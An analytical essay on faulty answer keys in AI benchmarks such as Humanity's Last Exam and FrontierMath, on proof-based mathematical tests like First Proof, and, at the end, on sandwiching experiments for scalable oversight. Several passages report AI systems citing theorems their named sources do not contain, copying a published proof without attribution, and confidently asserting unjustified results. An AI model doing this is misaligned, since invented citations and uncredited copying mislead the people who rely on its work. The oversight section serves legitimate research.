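A fixed answer key holds every model to the same standard, but the key can be wrong. When it is, a grader that only compares responses with the key marks correct ones wrong and gives credit to any that repeat the question author's mistake.

The effect on scores is easy to work out. Let e be the share of questions with a faulty statement or key, a the share of sound questions that a model answers correctly, and m the share of faulty questions on which it happens to match the key. The measured score is

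M = (1 − e)a + em

If the answer key is wrong for 15% of the questions, a model that solves 60% of the other questions and never matches a wrong key scores 51%. A model that answered every question correctly would score 85%, and a higher score would require matching some of the wrong keys.

To estimate e, an auditor needs a way to establish the right answer without relying on the key. A mathematician can redo the calculation, and a chemist can look for a published measurement. A historian who wants to know whether grain prices caused a war has no such procedure. This difference affects which errors auditors can find and what they do with doubtful questions.

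### Checking answers against the literature

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the auditors used their search agent, Crow, together with independent experts. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the stored answers, or about 93 questions, and supported about 50%. The auditors called the remaining 20% or so "nuanced", because the verdict depended on how one read the question.

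One of these questions is about how long an opened single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour and cites the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, so anyone with the document can check the answer. FutureHouse read the standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring immediate use of ampoules, and an independent expert agreed.

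A second, less clear example is a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The listed answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that some chemists doubt whether it counts as noble. The question's writer could reply that oganesson sits in the noble gas column of the periodic table. Since the two sides agree about the atoms and disagree only about what "noble gas on Earth" covers, another experiment would not settle the matter.

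The audit's main weakness is that it treats the published literature as the standard of truth. HLE accepts questions based on unpublished research, and Phan and colleagues say they wanted knowledge from contributors' own experiments because it goes beyond what is on the internet. A paper that contradicts such an answer may be out of date. Failing to find support for an answer is also weaker evidence against it than finding a contradiction. One multiple-choice question asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the keyed answer is nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for this. But several of the other options are species native to New Zealand, where the author says no snakefly has ever been found, so nectar may still be the best choice.

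FutureHouse also had an interest in showing what its search agent could do, though the experts somewhat reduced the risk of the agent misreading a paper. The 3.7-point margin of error doesn't account for any of these problems, since an unfair standard would shift the whole estimate.

Careful question writers could still produce a rate near 29%, because HLE's difficulty filter favours questions with faulty keys, which models rarely match. If every faulty question passed the filter, and reviewers then accepted faulty and sound questions equally often, 29% of the accepted questions would be faulty even if only 5.4% of all attempts were (0.29 × 0.186, where 0.186 is the share of all attempts that got past the models). This assumes that chemistry and biology questions passed the filter about as often as the rest.

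According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set after the audit. Keeping only the questions whose answers the literature supported would leave about 160 of the 321. This would remove the contradicted questions, but also about 64 nuanced ones whose answers nobody had shown to be wrong.

### The makers count disagreement

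Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper, which cites the FutureHouse audit and reports their own error checks. They had recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. The students, organisers and question writers then discussed each suspected error until they reached consensus. This process gave an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public set, or about 385 of the 2,500 questions.

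The preprint reports 300 questions in each of the two audit rounds, while *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports 200. The sampling margin is about 4 points for 300 questions and 5 for 200, so the difference matters little.

After the first round, the organisers looked for features that imprecise questions had in common, including answers that relied on rounded numbers and open-ended formats. They removed or revised similar questions throughout the set before drawing the second sample, which produced the 15.4% disagreement rate. An author can fix a rounding problem by stating the number of decimals, but fixing an open-ended question usually means asking something narrower. The organisers had therefore lowered the disagreement rate partly by enforcing the format more strictly, and a question could be removed or revised even if no one had found its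 answer wrong.

Phan and colleagues also reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health separately and found disagreement on about 18% of them. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, but some of those questions were cleared after input from other reviewers and the question's author. They explain that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed.

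This puts the two sides closer together than their headlines suggest. FutureHouse's interval starts at about 25%, which is the rate the makers get when they count every objection raised by only one reviewer. The two sides still disagree about whether discussion corrects mistaken objections or leads reviewers to drop valid ones. It can do both, since reviewers learn from each other, but an author who stands to lose a prize or a co-authorship has a reason to keep arguing. A fair estimate of the true error rate for these subjects seems to be between 18% and 29%.

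Disagreement is still different from error. An expert may change their mind about the ampoule after reading the standard more carefully, but two doctors can know all the same facts about the 82-year-old woman and still disagree on whether she needs an anticoagulant. Phan and colleagues note that physicians often disagree on complex health topics, and offer this as one reason for the high disagreement rate in medicine. But a test maker could bring that rate close to zero by asking only about matters physicians agree on. A low rate may therefore mean that the answers are reliable, or that the questions avoid the difficult part of the field.

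### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba and on its Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts first judged each question's statement, answer and explanation. Several models then attempted each question repeatedly, and internal experts made the final decision. They confirmed 668 questions (27%) without changes. For questions that looked faulty but repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and other experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) were labelled uncertain.

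Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the author's explanation, which the grader does not use, so fewer than 1,143 answer keys were wrong. We can use the paper's scores to estimate e, the share of questions with a fault that could affect grading. By the formula for M, if the sound questions stay the same, repairing the faulty ones raises the overall score by e times the gain on the faulty questions. So e is the overall gain divided by the gain on the faulty questions. The table shows results on text-only questions.

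| Model | Original HLE | After repair | Overall gain | Gain on questions with a changed statement or answer | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 | 29.9 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 | 30.1 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 | 38.0 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 | 34.0 | 26% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 | 34.3 | 24% |
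| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 | 39.6 | 29% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 | 34.8 | 26% |

About 26% of the text-only questions, or roughly 560, seem to have had a fault in the statement or the answer. This is well above the makers' figure of 15.4%, but Zhai and colleagues also count garbled notation as a fault, and it accounted for nearly all the faulty statements in computer science. The paper summarises the overall gains as 7 to 10 points, though its text and table differ slightly for some models.

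The gains may be somewhat overstated. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the new keys could favor the answers models tend to give, even though experts made the final decisions. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the repaired questions, compared with 43.3% overall. A bias toward models' answers would produce this gap, but so would the difficulty filter, since an easy question that passed the filter because its key was wrong becomes easy again once the key is corrected.

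Faulty keys had lowered all seven models' scores. Repairing the keys left the models in the same order, except that it separated two that had been tied.

### Which questions could be repaired

Some corrections required little more than a textbook. One medical question describes a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's muscles. The original answer for the site of the damage was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

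Other repairs required more interpretation. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. One question asks how often the target accepts if the same model is used for both roles. The author answered "less than 1", because the computer processes the two roles differently, which introduces small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1. The chance of acceptance is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and for identical models that ratio is 1. Both answers are defensible, so before correcting the original, the auditors had to decide whether the question was about the algorithm or about real machines running it.

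The auditors attempted decisions like this only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. They put questions from fields with "weak verification boundaries or subjective conventions" in the uncertain set. A flawed history question therefore could not get a corrected answer key, as a flawed chemistry question could, even if its only fault was a wrong date that a historian could quickly fix.

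This rule makes the paper's figures by subject easy to misread. Among mathematics questions, the auditors judged 59.6% of the answers valid, 36.8% invalid and less than 4% uncertain. In humanities and social science, in engineering and in the "other" category, they judged fewer than 30% valid and roughly two-thirds to three-quarters uncertain. These percentages cover only the 1,832 questions that the auditors had not confirmed at the first stage, so they do not mean that most of HLE's humanities answers are doubtful. The uncertain shares are also high partly because the auditors had decided in advance to send doubtful questions in these fields to the uncertain set.

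The auditors marked 65.9% of the explanations in mathematics as wrong but almost none in the humanities, where they marked most as uncertain. Auditors have to work through an explanation before they can find an error in it, so the difference in error rates doesn't show that HLE's historians reason better than its mathematicians.

Engineering and physics show that whether a field is checkable or contested doesn't fully determine whether its questions are repaired or left uncertain. Many engineering questions have numerical answers, but Zhai and colleagues left the field out of the repair work. They recruited experts in the five fields they repaired, so a shortage of engineers may be part of the reason. Physics was eligible for repair, yet the auditors judged only 30% of the statements in their unconfirmed physics questions valid and left most of the rest uncertain. The rule can't explain this.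 Physics also isn't full of clashing values, and the specialists who reviewed the CritPt physics problems repaired 19 of the 21 faulty ones.

Zhai and colleagues used "uncertain" for questions that needed unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside source, or expertise they did not have, and for questions on which experts continued to disagree. More work could resolve the first three kinds, but consulting more experts on the last might only confirm that the field is divided.

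### FrontierMath's errors

FrontierMath contains no history or law, so its audits show how auditing works when every question belongs to a checkable field. Epoch AI had earlier arranged second reviews of a random sample of problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. At that rate, 17 or 18 of the original 350 problems would contain errors.

That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but promised new scores only after a thorough human review. In June, it released a version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147, or 42% of the original set.

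AI thus flagged suspect problems, and people decided what to do about them. The announcement does not describe how the flagging worked. One common method, which Zhai and colleagues used on HLE, is to have models solve each problem and look for answers that disagree with the key. This becomes useful only once models are strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 problems have wrong keys and that a model never matches a wrong key. A weak model that solves 10% of the problems with correct keys disagrees with the key on 92 problems, and the key is wrong in only 22% of them. A strong model that solves 90% disagrees on 28, and the key is wrong in 71% of them, so the mathematicians have fewer problems to check and most of those contain real errors.

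Better models may therefore explain much of the gap between 5% and 42%. Human review is also harder than it seems, because a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently can easily accept the same hidden assumption. The two figures may also be based on different definitions of an error.

Epoch AI corrected nearly all of the faulty problems, but it removed a larger share of them in Tier 4, the hardest tier. In Tiers 1–3 it corrected 123 and removed 5. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed 7, more than a third of the faulty problems there. These removals reduced Tier 4's share of the whole set from 14.3% to 12.7%. Even in pure mathematics, some problems are hard to repair, and here they were concentrated among research-level problems.

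backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short news item based on Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar. This is the same pattern as on HLE. Anyone who used the old scores to compare models was probably not misled much, but anyone who used them to judge how far models were from expert mathematicians was.

### How cleaning narrows a test

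Epoch AI repaired 92% of the problems in which it had found errors. Zhai and colleagues repaired 62% of the HLE questions they had not confirmed, and none outside their five chosen fields. This adds another step at which subjects can drop out. If auditors confirm a share c of a field's questions and repair a share r of the rest, the share that survives is

c + (1 − c)r

If r is high in one field and zero in another, the two fields will end up with different shares of the cleaned test, even if their questions are equally good.

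The size of this effect on HLE depends on how many questions the auditors confirmed in each subject, but the paper's analysis gives only percentages by subject, not counts. The totals still suggest that the other fields lost share. The five repairable fields make up 78% of HLE, or about 1,950 questions, and the others 22%, or about 550. The confirmed and repaired questions together number 1,811, so the other fields would need about 398 of them to keep their 22%. Since none of their questions were repaired, all 398 would have to come from the confirmed set. The auditors would then have confirmed 72% of the questions in the other fields and only 14% in the five repairable ones. That is possible, but it would be surprising, because the auditors considered the other fields harder to verify.

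If the auditors instead confirmed the same 27% in every field, the shares would change as follows.

| Group | Original HLE | Confirmed and repaired questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five repairable fields | 1,950 (78%) | 1,664 (92%) |
| Humanities and social science | 225 (9%) | 60 (3%) |
| Engineering and other | 325 (13%) | 87 (5%) |

On this assumption, 85% of the questions in the five fields would remain, compared with 27% in the other fields. The humanities, which already made up little of the test, would lose about two-thirds of their share.

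The cleaned test can also become narrower within a subject. Zhai and colleagues required every repair to preserve what the question was meant to test, and set aside questions where this was impossible. Correcting a wrong answer key for an anatomy question easily meets that condition. But a question about which treatment to choose may have no single right answer, so the only repair is to ask about something else. The test could therefore keep most of its medical questions but lose those closest to the decisions doctors make.

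Zhai and colleagues defend their caution by arguing that a flawed question biases the results, while leaving out a valid one mainly reduces coverage and adds no measurement error. This is right if the score describes only the questions that remain. But people also read HLE scores as a measure of general academic ability, and the missing questions are not a random sample. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in the five repairable fields and 40% in the others. With the shares in the table, its score would rise from 55.6% to 58.4% without any change in its answers or the answer keys.

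The loss is not permanent, since Zhai and colleagues released the uncertain questions, labeled with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Another team could recruit historians and engineers to continue the work. Models' stated confidence might help the team decide which questions to review first, because it rose by between 1.8 and 11.1 points on average when the auditors repaired faulty statements. But models should also have low confidence when experts are divided, so the team could not use low confidence to identify which questions it could fix.

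## What exact answers leave out within mathematics

Mathematics loses fewer questions than most subjects between first draft and audit, but exact-answer tests still leave out proofs, on which mathematicians spend much of their time. Such a test stores at most a number that a proof yields along the way, and many proofs yield no number.

Some branches of mathematics therefore supply more usable questions than others. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that RealMath, a benchmark that turns results from new research papers into questions with short numerical or symbolic answers, leans toward fields with "constructive" theorems, such as probability and statistics. A question writer can easily ask for a formula for the average length of a queue, but can ask for little from a theorem that no space of a certain kind can be flattened.

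### Right numbers from wrong arguments

A model that cannot prove a result can often find the answer in other ways. It can calculate small cases and extend the pattern, which is enough to count the primes of the form n⁴ + 4ⁿ. It can search numerically for the largest value of an expression, get 1.41421, and answer √2. Or it can assume that the best arrangement is the most symmetrical one, which is often true and sometimes very hard to prove. FrontierMath's large answers protect it against blind guessing but not against these methods, which all involve real calculation.

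*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of research-level problems in which a model first writes a proof and then answers short follow-up questions. In one example, the task is to find a formula for N_g, the number of stable graphs of genus g with exactly three edges. A stable graph is a connected network in which each point carries a whole number, and a point labelled 0 must have at least three edge ends attached. The genus is the sum of the labels plus the number of independent loops. The follow-up questions ask for N₃, N₈ and N₁₀₀₀₀, which are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276.

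Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated the first three values, which are 2, 9 and 21 for genus 2, 3 and 4. It then claimed, without any justification, that N_g must be a quadratic polynomial. Only one quadratic passes through those values:

2 + 7(g − 2) + 5(g − 2)(g − 3)/2

This formula gives 119 for N₈, close to the true value of 114. For N₁₀₀₀₀ it gives about 250 million, less than a four-hundredth of the true value. The correct formula is cubic, and its coefficients depend on the remainder when g is divided by 6. Gemini still earned credit for N₃, and would have received full marks on a test where that number was the only answer required.

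Asking for N₁₀₀₀₀ catches this mistake but would not catch a correct guess. GPT-5 worked out from theory that the formula had to be cubic with six cases, calculated enough values to find the coefficients, and got full marks for its solution. Another model could guess the same form from a table of values and fit the same coefficients. It would get all three numbers right without knowing why the pattern continues, and a grader using only the answer key could not distinguish it from GPT-5.

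### Grading the answer and the proof

The first version of IMProofBench, in 2025, had 39 problems, and GPT-5 solved 22% of them. The current version has 77 problems and 129 follow-up questions, and it does not filter problems by difficulty. Models can search the web and run mathematical software. Each problem's author grades the proofs from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-5.4 completely solved 49% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 32%. In December 2025, GPT-5 solved one of the benchmark's 23 open research questions.

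Schmitt and colleagues scored 45 of the problems on both final answers and complete proofs. GPT-5.4 got 75% on the final answers to those 45. Its 49% for complete proofs covers the whole benchmark, so the 26-point difference is only a rough guide to how much harder the proofs were. The correlation between final-answer scores and proof grades is more informative. It was 0.51, so about a quarter of the variation in one goes along with variation in the other (0.51² = 0.26).

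Schmitt and colleagues conclude that final answers are a useful proxy for ability but that human grading adds essential detail. The correlation may somewhat understate the connection because human grades are noisy. When two people graded the same solution, they gave the same score in 56% of comparisons and came within one point in 90%. Some follow-up questions ask about special cases, so a model can answer them with valid reasoning and still fail to prove the general result.

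The graders agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 93.7% of comparisons, but on whether the logic was faulty in only 66.7%. Mathematicians also find answers easier to judge than arguments. This is partly because a failed proof often contains just one unjustified step, which the model may present as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut independently, so their agreement is not a reliable sign that a proof is correct.

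*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found much larger gaps between models on proofs than on final answers. Its test, ProofGrid, uses a simple logical notation that lets a program check every step. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% on a set of MATH problems with final answers, but on one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks they scored 49% and 94%. OpenAI's o4-mini, with a reported 99.5% on AIME 2025, consistently finished in the bottom half of the 24 models on ProofGrid. These comparisons use different problems, and a model may do badly on ProofGrid because the notation is unfamiliar. But they show that models with nearly equal final-answer scores can differ greatly in another kind of reasoning.

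### Why First Proof rejected automatic grading

In First Proof, research mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished work. Abouzaid and colleagues started the project because most mathematical benchmarks used contest questions, which they consider an artificial domain. They also note that FrontierMath's whole-number and symbolic answers make its problems suitable for both automatic grading and training models by trial and reward. If developers train models on many such problems, scores on them could rise faster than the models' ability to do research.

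The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that some mathematicians call the problems AI companies use "contrived" or "restrictive". Companies have at times paid about $5,000 for a single problem. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, declined an invitation to write problems in April 2025 because he wanted a broader, independent and public effort.

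Each question in the first round, in February 2026, had to come up naturally in its author's research and have a proof of about five pages or less that was not yet online. The organisers published ten questions and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. They describe the questions as a sample of what mathematicians are really working on, but the page limit excluded longer arguments, and many of the questions came from lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a main theorem.

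The questions covered subjects from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. In one of them, each point of a graph is given a number, and each edge contributes the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. A set of points is ε-light if the edges between its points contribute at most a fraction ε of the graph's total, whatever the numbers are. The question is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every graph with n points has an ε-light set of at least cεn points.

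The bare answer to this question, and to seven of the others, is one word. FrontierMath could not use these eight because a blind guess would be right half the time. In one of the remaining two, the model must state and prove a characterisation of a property, and in the other it must explain an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. All ten are precise questions that a specialist can grade, but none has the kind of answer FrontierMath requires.

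The proofs were difficult to grade. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the First Proof team found that publicly available systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and said in one statement that five of its proofs were probably correct, and in another that six were. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much people had helped. These difficulties led the organisers to run the next round themselves and recruit referees.

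### Ten problems, four systems and thirty referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new problems with proofs of up to eight pages. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and check their work, built by academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, at UCLA, and at Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The organisers had first tried the problems on several weaker models, which solved none of the final ten, so this test did have a form of difficulty filter.

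Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if they judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. "Major" in the table means the approach might work but would need substantial repair.

| Problem | ProofCouncil (ETH/Aarhus) | Moonshot (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus (Princeton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Pass | Pass | Pass | Reject |
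| 2. Discrete geometry | Pass | Pass | Pass | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Pass | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Pass | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | None | Pass | Pass | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Pass | Pass | Pass | Reject |
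| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Cost of the run | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil produced nothing on problem 6 because of a technical failure, and technical faults also damaged some of Momus' runs. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 impressed the referees because it used a new approach and proved more than the human solution did at an intermediate stage. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper it named does not contain it.

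Problems 1, 5, 7 and 8 have yes-or-no answers, so answers and proofs can be compared directly. Judging by the referees' summaries, 12 of the 16 submissions on these problems reached the right answer, but only 8 had a proof that passed. On problem 8, three systems rightly favoured "yes", but none proved it. On problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reached the right conclusion by citing a theorem as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one. Closing that gap was the problem's main difficulty, and according to the summary, a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

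An answer key could even reverse the marks on Problem 3. Several coins each land heads with probability p, and their weights add up to 1. The task is to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

Two simple examples rule out most values of p. With two coins of weight 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, one head weighs less than p, so both coins must land heads. This happens with probability p², which is less than p. With three coins of weight 1/3 and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must land heads, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is also less than p throughout the range. For example, it is 0.352 when p = 0.4. The remaining values are 1/2, 1 and everything up to 1/3.

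The inequality holds at p = 1/2 and p = 1. The mathematicians who set the problem suspect that it also holds for all p up to 1/3, but could prove this only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They think the full result may be about as hard to prove as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both submitted proofs of the inequality for the whole suspected range. The referees rejected them because they relied on intermediate results that were false or that the cited papers did not contain. ProofCouncil submitted a correct proof for only certain fractions below 1/3, and it passed. A test that stored the suspected range as its answer would have given the point to Moonshot and ChatGPT but not to ProofCouncil. A careful test maker could not have stored that answer, though, because nobody had proved it.

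In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported a third round with ten new problems, whose known proofs ran to at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, and ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, answered nine. First Proof counts both scores as two higher than in June, apparently by crediting ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to the technical failure. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The referees deducted points for incorrect answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they were stuck, and Anthropic's system left some problems unanswered.

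First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that the referees scored exposition and attribution separately from correctness. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. In June, ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 had followed parts of a published paper almost line by line, including its labels, without citing it. The mathematics was correct, but a journal would probably have rejected the solution immediately. Neither fault could affect a score based on final answers.

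### Letting a computer check the proof

Thirty specialists had to meet in person to grade 39 solutions in June, which would be hard to repeat for every new model. Formal proofs can be checked without such a meeting. The model writes its argument in Lean, the proof language used in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, and the proof passes if Lean verifies every step, however unusual the argument is.

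Lean can check proofs of claims about infinitely many cases, which no list of examples could establish. The most prominent such claim is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof on 20 November 2026 that he had developed with Claude. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. The proof has about 17 million lines, and no human yet fully understands it. An exact-answer version of the problem would require only a "yes" or "no" on whether the hypothesis is true, and "yes" had been the sensible guess for generations.

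Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Lean confirms that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but cannot confirm that this claim is the famous problem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who writes a − b = 0 to mean that a equals b has instead written that a is no larger than b, which may be much easier to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, checkers could compare Alpöge's statement with the one already in Mathlib.

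Newer research often uses concepts that no Lean library yet contains. Problem 10 in the second batch asks for a proof that certain algebras are "properly proximal", and Momus invented a wrong definition of that term. If a model could supply its own definitions, Lean might accept a valid proof about the wrong thing. Test makers therefore have to write the definitions and the statement themselves, which is easier for problems about whole numbers or graphs than for problems about recently invented objects. Many of Paul Erdős' questions need only elementary concepts, which probably helped with FrontierMath Erdős. GPT-6 Astra still solved only two of its 68 problems, but that reflects how hard unsolved problems are and isn't evidence that Lean was the obstacle.

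Some mathematical tasks have no single statement to formalize. Problem 9 in the second batch asks for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a natural collection of objects that they count. Three systems gave different correct interpretations. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was the nicest and found the other two slightly unnatural. Lean could confirm that each collection has the right size, but it can't test whether an interpretation is natural or explains anything.

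### Testing a solution with a program

*FrontierMath: Open Problems*, from Epoch AI, offers an alternative to formal proof by using programs to test an object that the model submits. These programs can confirm that there is an x with property P when x is finite and a computer can test P in a reasonable time. They can also disprove a general claim by checking a counterexample, but they cannot prove that something holds in every case.

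Only one problem in First Proof's second batch clearly seems to fit this form. Problem 7 asks whether a certain kind of geometric object, built from a string of symbols, can always be shrunk to a point. The answer is no, and a suitable string gives a counterexample. A program could build the object from the string and calculate whether it has a hole. This was also the only problem that all four systems solved. That is weak evidence, but it suggests that a test made up only of such questions could overstate how well systems can do mathematical research.

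A program can test a proposed object without anyone translating the problem into Lean, and a person can usually see what the object is. Lean can express far more claims, but a Lean proof may be too long for anyone to read.

### Did final answers predict the proofs?

One could reply that none of this mattered much in practice. Models improved quickly on final-answer mathematics, and in 2026 they also produced serious proofs, not only for the Riemann hypothesis. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids. In October it posted hundreds of solutions to unsolved problems, though Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* warns that these could take time to confirm. Someone who had extrapolated from FrontierMath scores would have expected progress like this, which would probably have surprised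 anyone who had dismissed the scores as pattern-matching.

The reply is right that a model must be able to do a great deal of real mathematics to solve almost every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and that some of that ability carries over to proofs. The famous results are weaker evidence of how much carries over, because people rarely hear about the failed attempts. Alpöge also guided Claude toward a promising approach, so the Riemann proof does not show what Claude would have done alone. First Proof's results are stronger evidence because the organisers counted every attempt and allowed no help.

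These results suggest that final answers are a poor guide to how well a model can write proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier but only seven of First Proof's ten problems. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the gap does not measure the effect of the answer format. Still, Astra's FrontierMath score did not mean that it could solve almost any well-posed research problem in October.

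Final answers may also be a poor guide to which models can write proofs. The third round included Humanize, a system built on Kimi K3, a model whose internals are public. Every solution it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Kimi K3 came out in the summer of 2026, so this puts Humanize more than half a year behind. Epoch AI had estimated that such models lag by roughly four months across general benchmarks. Those benchmarks are not all exact-answer tests, and this was one system on ten problems, but First Proof considers the gap large enough to test systems built on such models separately next time.

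Final-answer scores are therefore reasonable evidence that a leading model's mathematics is improving, but much weaker evidence that a particular proof is right, as the rejected solutions to problems 5 and 8 show. A mathematician who wants to build on a lemma needs to know whether it has been proved, and cannot learn that from an average score.

### Choosing questions and definitions

Every test described so far gives the model a question someone else has chosen. Abouzaid and colleagues argue that most of the important parts of modern research come earlier, when mathematicians work out what the question is and develop a framework for answering it. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a process that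 describes how such objects change.

Problem 7 shows how much a test can leave out even when it uses real research. Its author says the novelty lies in the definition of the geometric object. The researchers spent two or three hours trying to prove that the object always has a certain property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems also found a counterexample, but they were given the definition and didn't have to invent an object worth studying.

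In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist and one of the First Proof mathematicians, said he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". Most of the proofs described above came later, and some may contain ideas that would change his mind. Proof tests cannot settle whether models produce new ideas, because a model can pass them with standard methods.

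In their June report, Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposals for an experiment to measure whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A grader would have no obvious reference answer to compare such work with. A definition's value may become clear only after other people have used it for decades, and two mathematicians who agree that every proof in a paper is correct can still disagree about whether its subject is worth pursuing. In this respect, choosing what to study in mathematics is as much a matter of judgment as deciding whether two firms should merge.

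## What exact-answer sets can show about overseeing AI

The referees in First Proof could reject a flawed proof because they knew the subject as well as its author did. Many people who supervise AI systems will know less than the system does about the work they are checking. To test whether a supervision method helps such people, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the participants don't.

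If participants could see the answer key, the experiment would only test copying. A key that the researchers can't trust causes a less obvious problem. If participants choose between two answers and pick the right one with probability a, they match a wrong key with probability 1 − a. With a share e of the keys wrong, the measured score is

M = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)

When a method raises a by some amount, M rises by only (1 − 2e) times that amount. If 15% of the keys are wrong, roughly the rate at which experts disputed HLE's answers, a true gain of 10 points would show up as 7. At 29%, FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology, it would show up as about 4. Whenever a model persuades participants to reject a wrong answer in the key, the experiment also counts good supervision as a failure.

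### A sandwiching run, step by step

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, proposed sandwiching in 2021. In one of her examples, people with no medical training try to get only sound medical advice from a language model, without consulting a clinician or a medical book.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design. Non-experts adjust the model, or their way of using it, until they believe it does the task reliably, and then experts check whether it does. Researchers repeat this cycle to find a method that people could trust on the first attempt, with no expert to correct them. For their own experiment, they simplified the design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts, which meant using test questions instead of something like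 medical advice.

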